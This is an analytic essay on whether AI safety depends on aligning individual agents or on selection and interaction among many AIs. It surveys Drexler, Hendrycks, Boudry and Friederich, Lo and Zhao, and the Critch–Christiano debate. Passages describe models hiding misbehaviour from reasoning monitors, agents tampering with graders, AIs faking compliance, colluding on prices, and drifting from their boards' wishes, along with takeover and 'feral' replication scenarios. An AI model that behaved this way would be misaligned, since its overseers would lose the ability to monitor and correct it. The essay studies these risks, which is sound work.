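The engineer Eric Drexler rejects the idea that intelligence implies having goals. In *The Resource Frame*, an essay revised in January 2026, he argues that we expect intelligent systems to have drives because every intelligent creature we know evolved. Animals that failed to survive left no descendants, so self-preservation shaped every other animal trait. Developers instead adjust a model to do better on tasks, which doesn't directly reward the model for continuing to exist.

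Drexler would rather treat AI as a pool of capabilities that people organise. Some models could draft plans and others could criticise them. People would then choose between the plans, and other models would carry out parts of the work with limited authority and resources. He thinks this arrangement could achieve superhuman results without any powerful agent that pursues its own objectives.

He accepts that models can behave in goal-directed ways, since they learn from text written by people with goals. He also accepts Bostrom's reasoning about intermediate goals, provided a system actually pursues final goals. But he argues that the two sides have different burdens of proof. Anyone who claims that capability always brings dangerous agency has to show that this holds for every sufficiently capable system, while he needs only one workable design that avoids it.

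The main reply is that people are already building agents out of the pool. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who sides with Drexler in *What Does AI Want?*, writes that language models do nothing unless someone asks them something. That is true of a bare model, but a company can put one in a loop that keeps prompting it for weeks. Having a human approve every step is slow and expensive, so competitors have a reason to remove the approval. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* notes such pressures in its discussion of Drexler's earlier work. One safe design also isn't enough if a thousand businesses each choose their own software.

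This reply seems right, but it changes the original argument. The goals now come from what companies build and customers buy, rather than from intelligence itself. Laws and contracts can affect those choices. The choices are also a form of selection, so this defence of the agent-first view relies partly on reasoning about populations.

### Whether one AI could dominate

Bostrom introduced the term "singleton" in 2005 for a single agency with final control over the world. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023), which rejects the idea, identifies two assumptions behind it. The first is that an AI able to improve its own design and add hardware would use each improvement to make the next, so a small lead could grow quickly. The second is that power reinforces itself, and better technology lets the strongest party control more. Together they suggest that one AI, or several that had effectively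 merged, could end up in charge.

If one AI became dominant, the population models from the previous section would be much less useful. That AI would decide which other systems people could run or copy, so the fitness of every other variant, and almost everything else, would depend on its goals.

The alternative is many AIs with roughly equal power. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, observes that most discussion of AI has assumed a single winner. In the scenario *AI 2027*, for instance, one company's AI either takes over or divides the world with its closest rival. Millidge argues that weaker AIs could instead form coalitions against a leader, much as states do, and that the outcome depends partly on whether cyberwarfare favours attack or defence.

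A Palladium article makes the stronger claim that no singleton (a single agent that rules the world) could last. A singleton would need specialised parts, and these would develop conflicting interests, as armies, agencies and industries do. With no outside enemy to unite them, the parts would compete. The singleton's values would also become outdated as it changed the world they were meant for. The article adds that mathematical results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what a system can prove about itself, and that researchers who tried to design a provably stable agent failed.

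But those theorems limit what can be proved, and a system may stay stable for a long time without being able to prove that it will. In *Is Endogenous Exploration Sufficient* (2026), Millidge considers a case where better communication and alignment techniques make it easy to coordinate the parts of a large system. Decentralisation's only remaining advantages would then be in exploring new ideas and gathering information, and he leaves open whether a singleton could reproduce those internally.

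A misaligned AI could also do irreversible harm even if it ruled for only ten years before splitting into factions. As a commenter on RobertM's post points out, a less coherent agent can permanently disempower a more coherent one if it is sufficiently more intelligent. Palladium's objection therefore does little to weaken the case for preventing such a system. It does more to weaken the old hope, which the article attributes to Yudkowsky, that a friendly singleton could protect humanity indefinitely, since its factions might not keep its values.

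### Rules and the agents under them

Suppose instead that no AI gets a decisive lead, and a regulator tries to keep the thousand pricing agents from colluding. It could ban private messages between them, but the sellers in Anthropic's pricing game colluded through public prices alone. A misaligned agent could also look for gaps in the rules, behave well during inspections and hide its records. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents show that limits on agents can fail.

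The regulator would probably need AI monitors to keep up with so many fast agents. If the monitors are also misaligned, adding more of them may not help, particularly if they run on the same model as the agents they watch. The best reason to put individual alignment first is that the regulator has to be able to trust its monitors.

Rules can still be useful among imperfect agents. Human law works fairly well even though some people want to break it, partly because most of them can't recruit the police. Drexler complains that pessimists assume all goal-seeking AIs will coordinate and rebel. Rules can contain some misaligned agents as long as others will report them and the overseers understand what the agents are doing. Rules are most likely to fail when the agents are far more capable than their overseers, or when agents and overseers share the same fault.

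In an exchange with Andrew Critch, Christiano argued that aligned agents would also help with problems between agents. If the pricing agents reacted so quickly that prices swung wildly and every shop lost customers, an aligned agent would warn its owner, and the owners could have their agents negotiate a limit on how often prices change. People have always had trouble with such agreements, but tireless assistants that can predict the consequences and check that others comply should make them easier.

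For this to work, the agents need foresight and negotiating skill, which Christiano's definition of alignment doesn't include. They also have to deliver bad news. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, all 20 models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Other things being equal, the effect was about as strong as choosing a different question six times out of seven. An agreement may also affect people who don't gain from it. The skills that help shop owners calm a volatile market would also help them keep prices high, at the expense of customers who have no agent in the negotiation.

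### Why first does not mean sufficient

None of the four arguments implies that aligning every agent is enough. Aligned agents can still make harmful mistakes, and, as in the earthquake example, they may serve organisations that want different things. People can tell a system of aligned agents what to do about such problems and expect it to try, but they still have to agree on what it should do.

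If Minai is right that alignment can only ever be approximate, the number of agents matters too. Suppose each agent is about as well aligned as anyone can make it and behaves acceptably in 99.99% of its decisions. A million such agents, each making 100 decisions a day, would still make 10,000 unacceptable ones daily, and people would need rules, monitoring and ways to repair the damage.

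## The case that AI populations will evolve away from their training

An agent that behaves acceptably in 99.99% of its decisions still misbehaves in one of every 10,000. If the misbehaviour is profitable, it can spread as price-fixing did in the replicator example, because owners keep copying the agents that earn the most. People who expect selection to matter most think that training determines only a population's initial behaviour, and that which agents customers, companies and governments keep and copy determines how that behaviour changes.

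### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, bases the argument on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated for evolution by natural selection. Individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. None of these conditions requires genes, so they can hold for languages, car designs or software. For example, Microsoft once made Internet Explorer hard to avoid, but users left as it fell behind, and Microsoft's current browser uses the same underlying technology as Chrome, the rival that beat it.

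Hendrycks thinks AI systems will meet all three conditions. They will differ because a household, an army and a corporation want different things from an AI. They will resemble their predecessors because developers modify earlier models, train new ones on data from old ones and imitate competitors. Even a model trained from scratch usually reuses an existing architecture and datasets. AI systems will spread at different rates because people prefer ones that are accurate and cheap. Some harmful traits may also help a system spread. It may appear useful without being so, or a company may depend on it so heavily in its daily work that nobody dares to switch it off.

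These premises are hard to dispute, but they don't establish much, since spam filters satisfy them too. To reach a worrying conclusion, Hendrycks also needs selection to be strong compared with developers' safety efforts and to favour traits that are bad for people.

He expects competition to make selection strong, since companies that keep checking their AI's decisions will fall behind those that stop. He thinks competition has already changed the technology in a similar way. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could read. Developers later turned to deep learning because it performed better, although nobody can fully explain what such a system has learned. Selection could also work quickly, because its effect depends on the number of generations, and many generations of AI could fit into one human lifetime.

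Hendrycks argues that selection favours selfish AIs, meaning those whose behaviour spreads their own information at the expense of others, whatever their motives. He compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second can also make money by breaking the law when it expects to go undetected, so it will usually earn more. He thinks deception and the pursuit of power give agents a similar advantage.

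The comparison is persuasive because it doesn't rely on biology, but it holds only if the agent judges the risks well. An owner who has to pay the fines might prefer an agent that never considers breaking the law to one that misjudges the risks once a year.

Hendrycks's definition of selfishness is also very wide. It covers an AI that automates a task and leaves people jobless, even if the AI doesn't know what a human is. If nearly anything that sells well at somebody's expense counts as selfish, the claim that selection favours selfish AI is close to true by definition. The claim is alarming only if these systems also deceive people, seize power or resist shutdown, and that needs a separate argument. Hendrycks himself points out that a selfish system might do better by giving up some power, or even sacrificing itself for its relatives.

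Evolution has also produced vampire bats that feed hungry neighbours and ants that work all their lives for a queen. Hendrycks doubts that what usually explains such behaviour would protect people. Animals that trade favours do so because each has something to offer, and humans may eventually have little to offer a much more capable AI. Animals also help their relatives, but an AI's relatives are other AIs. Groups whose members cooperate can outcompete other groups, but a group made up only of AIs might outcompete one that includes slower humans. A wise AI might discover that harming people is wrong, but this would keep us safe only if reasoning can find moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and the AI acts on them.

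### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Dog breeding meets them too, and has produced many meek, obedient breeds. People kill dogs that attack humans, or at least stop them from reproducing, so aggression lowers a dog's fitness. Hendrycks takes his examples of selfishness from the wild, such as lions that kill the cubs of rival males. Boudry and Friederich think he defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws a conclusion that holds only where there is no breeder.

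Boudry and Friederich argue that present AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild. If developers and customers reject systems that deceive them, deceit lowers a system's fitness. Drexler's point that developers reward models for doing tasks, rather than for continuing to exist, supports the same conclusion. But Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated systems can still be dangerous. An army could select AI systems for how well they kill, just as some people breed dogs to fight.

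Hendrycks anticipated part of this objection. He argues that the line between natural and artificial selection matters little here, because the people doing the selecting face competitive pressure themselves. A company can choose a safer model over a more profitable one, but its rivals may then take its customers. Whether selection favors safer models therefore depends largely on what companies want and whether they can act on it under competition.

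Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer. Passengers care about safety, investigators examine every accident, and regulators set standards. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. Critics of nuclear power likewise expected competition to make reactors less safe, but reactors became safer.

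These cases show that competition can favour safety when customers recognise a dangerous product and its makers pay for accidents. Customers notice a plane crash, but they may never find out that an agent misled them, and when pricing agents collude, the shops that chose them gain at other people's expense. AI can also go wrong in far more ways than a reactor, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge, and its makers understand it less well. Boudry and Friederich reply that farmers bred plants and animals for thousands of years without understanding genetics, although some potato varieties turned poisonous. This is a good answer to the claim that selection becomes blind when the technology is opaque, but breeders can select only for what they notice. Darwin made this point in a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote, where he wrote that man acts "only on external and visible characters".

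This limit would matter most with an agent that understood what its testers wanted and hid any trait they would reject. Boudry and Friederich answer that only an agent with selfish aims would do this, so the hiding can't explain how it came to have those aims. This answer succeeds against Hendrycks's argument, but the aims could have another source, such as the training on long tasks that worries Soares. Testing would then remove only the agents that hide their aims badly.

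Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one scenario, in which AI systems begin to copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing power and money. Such systems would have "gone feral", and selection would favour whatever helped them survive. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection comes from an open environment. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve.

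Such systems might evolve faster than organisms for reasons besides short generations. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, they could pass on traits acquired during use and improve by design rather than through random mutation. A commentary in Stuff describes another route from the paper, in which a language model identifies an ability it needs to survive and replicate, then finds code that supplies it. Müller and his co-authors accept that controlling AI reproduction as a breeder does makes catastrophe less likely, and they want that control to be central and complete. This would be hard to achieve, because people already run downloaded models that no central body could recall.

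*Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, outlines a proposal by the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg that people and AI could one day function as a single "evolutionary individual", as two ancient microbes did when they fused into the first complex cell. Selection would then act on the combination, so an AI trait that ruined the human partners would probably end the AI's line too. Fusion may not be good for both sides, though, since one of those microbes became the mitochondrion, which can no longer live on its own. The institute describes the idea as speculative.

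### How Darwinian AI development is

Boudry and Friederich borrow their framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats populations as Darwinian to different degrees. He places them in an imaginary space, where each dimension is one way a population can be more or less like the textbook case of evolution by natural selection.

One dimension is the accuracy of copying, which must be high for natural selection to work but not perfect, because selection also requires variation. Copies of a model's weights are close to perfect, so nearly all the variation comes from people who fine-tune, retrain or redesign models.

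Another dimension is the smoothness of what biologists call the fitness landscape, meaning whether small changes in design make small differences to success. Organisms mostly improve by small steps, which works best in a smooth landscape. AI developers can take large steps, such as replacing a model with one designed from scratch.

Godfrey-Smith also asks how far an individual's success depends on its own features. An AI model's success probably depends partly on its features, but a model can also spread because its maker is rich or because it comes with a popular phone. Internet Explorer similarly did well for years for reasons that had little to do with its quality.

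Most animals have reproductive specialisation, meaning that only eggs and sperm contribute to the next generation, so an animal can't pass on what happens to its muscles. A running instance of a model is like a muscle cell, because what it learns during a task usually disappears with its context, and its successors come from the developer's training runs. This separation weakens when developers train new models on records of old ones at work.

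Boudry and Friederich also consider how often traits pass between lineages. Companies borrow one another's ideas and build on open models, so AI lineages mix. Boudry and Friederich give most weight to how far people direct the process. Engineers can foresee some effects of a change, and people deliberately choose which models to continue.

AI development differs greatly from a population of lions in most of these respects. That doesn't rule out the drift Hendrycks fears, because several of the differences could help it as easily as hinder it. For example, sideways copying makes it harder for any one lineage to evolve along its own path, but it also lets a profitable bad habit spread between companies even if the company that started it doesn't win the market. Direction is an exception because it can determine which traits win.

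### Where the Price equation puts the disagreement

An equation that George Price published in 1970 separates the ways a population can change. Let z be a model's score on some trait, such as compliance with a written specification, and let w be the number of copies or successors it leaves. Then, from one generation to the next,

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

Here w̄ is the average number of successors, and Δz is the difference between a model's score and the score of its successors. The first term, selection, is negative if models with low scores tend to leave more successors. The second term, transmission, is how much successors differ from the models they came from, with more weight on models that leave many. The replicator equation contains only the first term because it assumes that copies behave like their originals.

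Suppose two equally common models score 0.9 and 0.7 on compliance, an average of 0.8, and leave 1 and 1.5 copies respectively. If the copies are exact, the new average is (0.9 × 1 + 0.7 × 1.5)/2.5 = 0.78, so selection has lowered it by 0.02. If developers retrain every successor and raise its score by 0.05, that increase is the transmission effect. Selection still lowers the average by 0.02, so the average rises from 0.8 to 0.83.

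Hendrycks expects the selection term to be negative and large enough to overcome the developers' efforts. Boudry and Friederich answer that buyers who prefer compliant models would make the selection term positive, and that engineers who correct each new version would make the transmission term positive. Hendrycks's reply to both points is that, under competition, buyers may want profit more than compliance, and engineers may train the next version for profit as well.

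The result also depends on who does the retraining. If only the developer of the more compliant model adds the 0.05, the gain exactly offsets that model's shrinking share of the population in the first generation, and the average stays at 0.8. In the second generation, the average falls to about 0.79. The developer has by then raised its model to a perfect score, but the model's share of the population has shrunk from a half to less than a third. This illustrates Hendrycks's warning that safe systems from some developers won't be enough if others build less scrupulous systems that spread faster.

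However, selection can only act on differences between models. With only these two models and no retraining, average compliance can never fall below 0.7, however strong the competition is. It can fall further only if someone produces a less compliant model, by accident or on purpose. The effect of selection therefore depends on how much the available models differ as well as on the strength of competition.

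The equation holds for any population, whatever the numbers are, so it can't show who is right, but it does show what researchers would have to measure to find out.

### When selection could favour alignment

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes conditions under which selection wouldn't get rid of aligned systems, even if they leave fewer copies in ordinary times.

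In the model, an aligned instance spends part of its resources on a service to people, and a self-directed instance spends all of them on copying itself. Each lineage has an inherited probability, f, that an instance acts in the aligned way. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes three months to a year.

Helping people doesn't by itself give a lineage an advantage over others. If aligned instances make humanity richer and people then buy more AI, self-directed lineages benefit from the new demand without having helped. Aligned instances need some benefit that the others don't get, and Lo and Zhao identify one that comes from disasters. Instances of the same model share weights, hardware and suppliers, so a single fault can stop them all at once and leave them dependent on people to restore them. If people mostly restore the instances that have served them well,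 alignment is a small disadvantage in most generations but a large advantage in a generation when disaster strikes.

Some invented numbers illustrate the effect. In the 90% of generations that are normal, an aligned instance leaves 1.5 copies and a self-directed one leaves 2. In the other 10%, a shared failure occurs. An aligned instance then leaves 1 copy and a self-directed one leaves 0.05 on average, because people restore few self-directed instances.

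Averaged over all generations, self-directed instances leave about 1.8 copies each and aligned ones 1.45. But populations grow by multiplication, so one bad generation can wipe out the gains of several good ones. Over ten generations with one failure, 100 self-directed instances become 100 × 2⁹ × 0.05 = 2,560, while 100 aligned ones become 100 × 1.5⁹, or about 3,840. A lineage whose instances each have a 35% chance of acting in the aligned way ends with about 8,590, because it grows nearly as fast as the self-directed lineage in normal generations and loses much less of its population in the failure.

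The long-run growth rate of a lineage in this example is

G(f) = 0.9 ln(2 − 0.5f) + 0.1 ln(0.05 + 0.95f)

which is highest at f ≈ 0.35. If people restored both kinds of instance equally, the second part would no longer depend on f, and growth would be highest at f = 0.

Lo and Zhao's general formula for the share of aligned behaviour that selection favours, when people provide nothing except restoration, is

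f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(hA/hH)/r

If this comes out below 0, the share is 0, and if it comes out above 1, the share is 1. Here p is the probability of a shared failure, and c is the fraction of its normal copies that an aligned instance gives up. The accuracy of human targeting is s. People restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, and r = 2s − 1 is the difference between the two. After a failure, an instance leaves hA copies through its own efforts, and human restoration adds hH more.

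The first term is the value of the insurance. The second is the value lost because people restore some self-directed instances by mistake, and the third is the value lost because instances can recover without help. In the invented example, p is 0.1, c is 0.25, s is about 0.95 and hA is 0, which gives 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35.

Either deduction can cancel the insurance's whole value. With the same p and c, selection favours no alignment at all if people's accuracy is below about 76%, even if instances can't recover by themselves. With accuracy back at 95%, alignment disappears once an instance's own ability to recover reaches about 35% of what people provide. If failures are rare, the insurance has little value even before these deductions. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, with a 2% chance of failure and a 10% cost, restoration can support at most 20% aligned behaviour, even under the best conditions.

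The insurance also depends on instances making separate choices, but copies of one model often act alike. If every instance in a lineage does the same thing in a given generation, the lineage can't contain a mixture of behaviours, and selection favours either full alignment or none. In the example, selection narrowly favours full alignment, but it would favour none if the ability to recover were worth 2.6% of what people provide.

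It is hard to say what targeted restoration would look like today. When a service breaks down, its developer normally restores all of it, not just the instances that behaved well. Customers who leave an untrustworthy provider after a scandal come closer to what the model describes. They may also reward good behaviour in ordinary times, and Lo and Zhao find that this can have a much larger effect. If the extra reward for aligned instances offsets the disadvantage of being aligned, selection favours full alignment however rare failures are. In the invented example, the reward would have to equal about 28% of an instance's normal copies.

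Lo and Zhao tested 400,000 random combinations of parameters to see how often selection favoured enough alignment to keep the human population from shrinking as AI became very abundant. It did so in 2.4% of them when people provided only restoration, and in 36.4% when they also gave a reward worth 20% of normal copies. Lo and Zhao stress that these percentages aren't probabilities, because nobody knows the right ranges for the parameters. But the comparison suggests that what customers pay for every day matters more than which AIs they restore after a disaster.

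### Why the advantage may not last

The conditions that favour alignment can change as the population grows. A lineage could spend resources on its own backups and repair tools instead of services to people. In the model, the lineage switches completely to its own tools as soon as they give more protection for the same resources. Even without new tools, people's capacity to restore AI systems may be limited, so each instance gets less help as instances multiply. If self-directed instances can keep multiplying without any help, alignment eventually disappears permanently.

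People might also stop directing their help to the AI systems that behave well. Checking which systems do so takes effort, and if everyone benefits from the resulting alignment, each person is better off leaving the checking to others. Lo and Zhao model this as evolution among humans, with one inherited type who checks and another who doesn't. In their model, checking dies out unless enough people do it and gain from it privately. This result probably carries over to companies, which can start free-riding on each other's safety checks within a year, whereas human evolution seems far too slow to matter for AI.

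Instead of relying on rewards, people can directly limit the copying of systems that they judge to be self-directed. Lo and Zhao consider a case in which these judgments are wrong 10% of the time. Real compliance reduces a system's copies by 10%, faking compliance reduces them by 15%, and escaping control reduces them by 20%. If the penalty removes 10% of a system's copies, self-directed systems still do best. If it removes 30%, compliant systems do best. If it removes 90%, systems that fake compliance do best, because compliant systems are sometimes penalized by mistake and fakers never are. Compliant systems do best only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%.

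No system in this example has to plan a deception. Some variants happen to look better than they are, and copying spreads them. This weakens Boudry and Friederich's reply that deception presupposes selfish aims, at least for misleading behaviour. However, the upper limit on the penalty comes from the assumption that fakers always pass the test. If the judges caught some of them, people could use heavier penalties.

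If control ends, the aligned systems it favoured may become less common relative to self-directed ones. Suppose that fully aligned systems leave 5% fewer copies than self-directed ones in each AI generation, that people now restore all systems alike, and that 50 AI generations pass in one human generation (25 to 30 years). Over that time, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed instances falls to about 8% of its initial value (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077).

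The decline can be much slower if people still give aligned systems some preference. In three such cases that Lo and Zhao simulated, the population typically took between 600 and 2,200 AI generations to get close to its final level of alignment. At the same rate of 50 per human generation, that is at least three centuries. Technology and law will change many times before then, so the final level is little help in predicting the next few decades.

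Luck can matter as well. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations that had identical starting conditions and differed only in when failures happened. In these simulations, a larger human population could restore more AI systems and so encourage more alignment. Alignment reached the level that people needed within ten human generations in 52% of the runs. In the two runs that Lo and Zhao show in detail, frequent early failures helped people by holding back the growth of AI until alignment had caught up.

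### Evidence from real models

None of these papers measures selection among deployed models. Lo and Zhao say their main parameters are hard to estimate, and they have no record of the kind of shared failure their model requires. Some selection surely occurs, since customers adopt some models and drop others, and developers build on some and retire the rest. It is much harder to show that being less aligned helps a model leave more successors.

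Four kinds of record might help show which traits selection favours in AI systems, but each has problems. Adoption figures show which models spread, but a popular model may simply be cheaper, more capable or better advertised than its rivals. The number of modified versions people have made of an open model is closer to what biologists mean by fitness. But developers probably choose a model to modify for its size, licence and performance, and most of the modified versions may never be used. Distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another, shows that behaviour can pass between lineages. This supports Lewontin's condition that offspring resemble their parents, but it doesn't show which traits do best. Retirement removes all of a model's traits together, usually because its developer has a better model, so it is difficult to tell whether any one trait made a difference.

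Hendrycks's history of AI has the same weakness. Developers did give up systems they could inspect for systems that performed better, but this was one large change, and performance explains it. A system that people can't inspect also isn't necessarily selfish. Wang and colleagues found that all 20 models they tested tended to avoid unwelcome honest answers, which fits Hendrycks's prediction that systems that please their users will spread. But training on human feedback could produce the same tendency without any selection between models.

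The most relevant experiment that Lo and Zhao cite is by Baker and colleagues, who penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. This is good evidence that an imperfect test can reward concealment. But the models learned this during individual training, through a very large number of small adjustments. A company that chooses among five finished models applies much less pressure, so the effect might be weaker or take many generations to appear.

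Lo and Zhao also mention the OpenAI evaluation in which about 1,200 agents spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. The evaluation shows that current agents will try to get around a test, but not that agents that succeed leave more successors than those that fail.

There is strong evidence that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but very little about whether selection currently works for or against alignment. A developer could test this one trait at a time, for example by giving customers two versions of a model that differ only in how readily they admit mistakes and seeing which version people keep using. This would measure the selection term in Price's equation, but only for that trait and those customers.

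## The case that harm can come from interaction rather than from any agent

The sellers in Anthropic's pricing game colluded without any selection among them. Researchers who worry most about harm from interaction fear similar results on a much larger scale.

### Processes that don't depend on who takes part

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes processes that tend to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may walk in front at different times, but the destination stays the same. It may even be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to keep one walker away from the restaurant.

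Critch thinks some routes to catastrophe arise from interaction rather than from any one agent, so aligning or shutting down one company's AI wouldn't be enough to stop them. His main example is competition. If one firm refuses to automate, faster firms take its customers, and the market automates anyway. He calls this a control loop because it corrects departures from the trend, much as a thermostat corrects the temperature. He advises against treating the process itself as an agent. He also thinks some such processes protect people, such as a market in which regulators compete to find better ways of controlling AI risks.

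Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, wrote in a comment (posted as tkgilbert) that this kind of description is useful when roles, such as producer and consumer, explain an outcome better than the particular agents that fill them. An investigator would then ask whether the market has monopolies or unions, and whether firms have captured their regulators, before asking what any one firm intends. Gilbert thinks the most likely path to disaster is a market failure that may require new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms.

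### The production web

Critch's central story begins when software companies sell AI assistants that recommend business decisions. Managers find they can let the software run their staff directly. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so the tools spread to nearly every industry and replace even some chief executives.

The most automated companies negotiate fastest, and they increasingly trade with one another. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities join with new robotic factories to form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. One firm's software learns to do engineering work, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

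People are well off at this stage, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. But the companies switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, and regulators lose the records that would show what the companies are doing. Boards can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely appease them. The courts can't help much, since antitrust cases depend on harm to consumers and consumers are getting bargains. By the time people realise that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, nobody can stop the companies, because their factories are well defended and supply everyone's basic needs. The companies no longer need human goodwill, and less and less of what they do benefits people. Eventually they use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

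In a second version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In a third, the banks automate and governments demand detailed reports, but companies move to countries with looser rules, and other countries relax their own to keep up. Critch uses the common ending to argue that the order of events doesn't matter much. But he wrote all the endings himself, so their agreement illustrates his claim without supporting it. The stories also assume that inefficient firms quickly lose out to competitors, whereas large firms can stay inefficient for years and customers can boycott companies. In the discussion that followed, Critch put the chance that such a race between two or more cultures causes extinction this century at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3% at most. He gave no calculation for either number.

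The story is also hard to use against agent-focused methods because it seems to involve ordinary misalignment. Critch says the companies' true objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters that developers tuned for productive business practices. A simpler example can leave misalignment out by assuming that every AI obeys its owner perfectly.

### A race between two obedient AIs

Suppose two rival firms, A and B, are each run by an AI. Each AI can be careful and consult its board before every major decision, or be hasty and act at once. The table gives invented profits, with firm A's first.

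| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A is hasty** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A earns 4 from haste and 3 from care. If B is hasty, A earns 1 from haste and nothing from care. So an AI that acts only in the interest of A's owner will be hasty, and B's AI will be hasty for the same reason. Both firms earn 1, although both could have earned 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and making the AIs more obedient doesn't help, because each already makes the best available choice for its owner. Honest advice doesn't help either, because even an owner who fully understands the dilemma earns more from haste whatever the other firm does.

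A fine of more than 1 for each hasty firm would remove the trap, because care would then be the better choice in both columns. If the regulator catches only half the offenders, the fine has to be more than 2.

The firms may also stay careful without a regulator if they expect to meet again. Suppose each is careful until it sees the other being hasty, and is hasty from then on. If each round is followed by another with probability d, staying careful is worth an expected total of 3/(1 − d), while turning hasty is worth 4 + d/(1 − d). Staying careful is at least as good when d is at least 1/3. But if a firm can hide its haste for five rounds, d has to be at least about 0.8. Better monitoring could therefore sustain an agreement that would otherwise collapse.

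A third solution is to change what the AIs want. An AI that gives the rival's profit more than a third of the weight it gives its owner's will always be careful. But if one owner installs this considerate AI while the rival keeps an obedient one, the owner earns 0 and the rival earns 4. If both install considerate AIs they earn 3 each, and if neither does they earn 1 each. The choice of which AI to install has the same payoffs as the original race, so something outside the two firms would still have to make them choose considerate AIs.

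This all depends on the payoffs. If a firm earned only 2.5 by being hasty while the other was careful, perhaps because its mistakes were expensive, neither firm would want to be hasty as long as the other stayed careful. Both could still end up hasty because they distrusted each other, but two trustworthy advisers might be able to talk them out of it. Much of the argument about AI populations is over which of these two games real competition resembles.

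### Christiano's objection

In the discussion of the production web, Christiano asked Critch at which step a company's resources would be used against its shareholders if its AI serves them. He argued that competition explains why firms produce and invest a great deal, but doesn't determine what they do with the proceeds. An aligned firm could automate fully, join the web, grow about as fast as its rivals and still pay its shareholders. If water ran short, the AIs would put as much effort into securing it for people as into securing electricity for factories. Long before that, an aligned AI chief executive would explain the danger to its board, and the companies would have good reason to negotiate.

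Critch answered with a story about how the consultations end. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to hold fewer of them. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would like the others to stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, partly because antitrust law restricts deals between competitors. (This sits awkwardly with Gilbert's remedy. Stricter antitrust enforcement might prevent a dangerous concentration of power and also make it harder for firms to agree to slow down, unless the law made an exception.)

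Critch also objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives practically zero, so a number very close to 1 can behave very differently from 1. That calculation applies when one error ruins everything and nobody can repair it. If boards notice and correct errors, small departures from perfect alignment don't have to accumulate.

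Christiano replied that the automated chief executive in this story was plainly misaligned, since an AI that keeps its board content from day to day while drifting further from what the board really wants is a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. Part of the dispute is therefore about what "aligned" means. Critch counted the AI as highly aligned because it followed the board's order to go faster, whereas Christiano expected an aligned AI to keep its owners' resources available to them even when they weren't checking.

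They also disagreed about how much it costs a company to look after people in a competitive economy. Christiano thought the cost was very small. He imagined an economy that reinvests 99% of its income and a person who reinvests only 95%. He estimated that the person's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. (If growth is proportional to the reinvestment rate, the loss is closer to a third.) Such a slow decline leaves plenty of time to respond.

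Critch agreed that ignoring human values gives companies only a small advantage in the long run, but he expected a larger one in the early years. Each step could be too small to alarm a regulator, but the steps would add up. He also suggested that the production-maximising parts of rival companies or countries might cooperate with each other better than the people they were supposed to serve would, because their goals are simpler. Christiano asked for a concrete case. He argued that an American manufacturer that gave its know-how to Chinese rivals would do worse than one that sold it, so competition should eliminate that kind of generosity. Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less. Christiano's argument is stronger here. Any two firms can make a deal that benefits both, so Critch's example doesn't show that firms with simple goals have a special advantage.

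Another participant argued that the United States, its allies and China would probably act if honest AI advisers warned them, since they are willing to regulate companies for much weaker reasons than the risk of extinction. Together they account for a large share of the world economy and an even larger share of the AI industry. Someone else described a way this could fail. Two governments rely on AIs that sincerely try to help but are bad at military strategy, and the AIs persuade them that automatic retaliation is safe. These AIs are aligned by Christiano's definition, which covers motives but not skill. Critics of the example doubted that leaders would hand over such decisions to systems that couldn't predict the result.

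By the end, Critch and Christiano agreed that both alignment and cooperation matter. Critch still thought that a new researcher would do more good by working on how companies and countries can bargain. Christiano still thought that aligning individual systems was the easiest way to make progress, and that aligned systems could help with much of the bargaining. The two-firm race supports Critch in showing that owners can ask for haste even with perfect advice. It doesn't show how a company's resources would come to be used against its own shareholders, and the production web story doesn't explain this without some failure of alignment.

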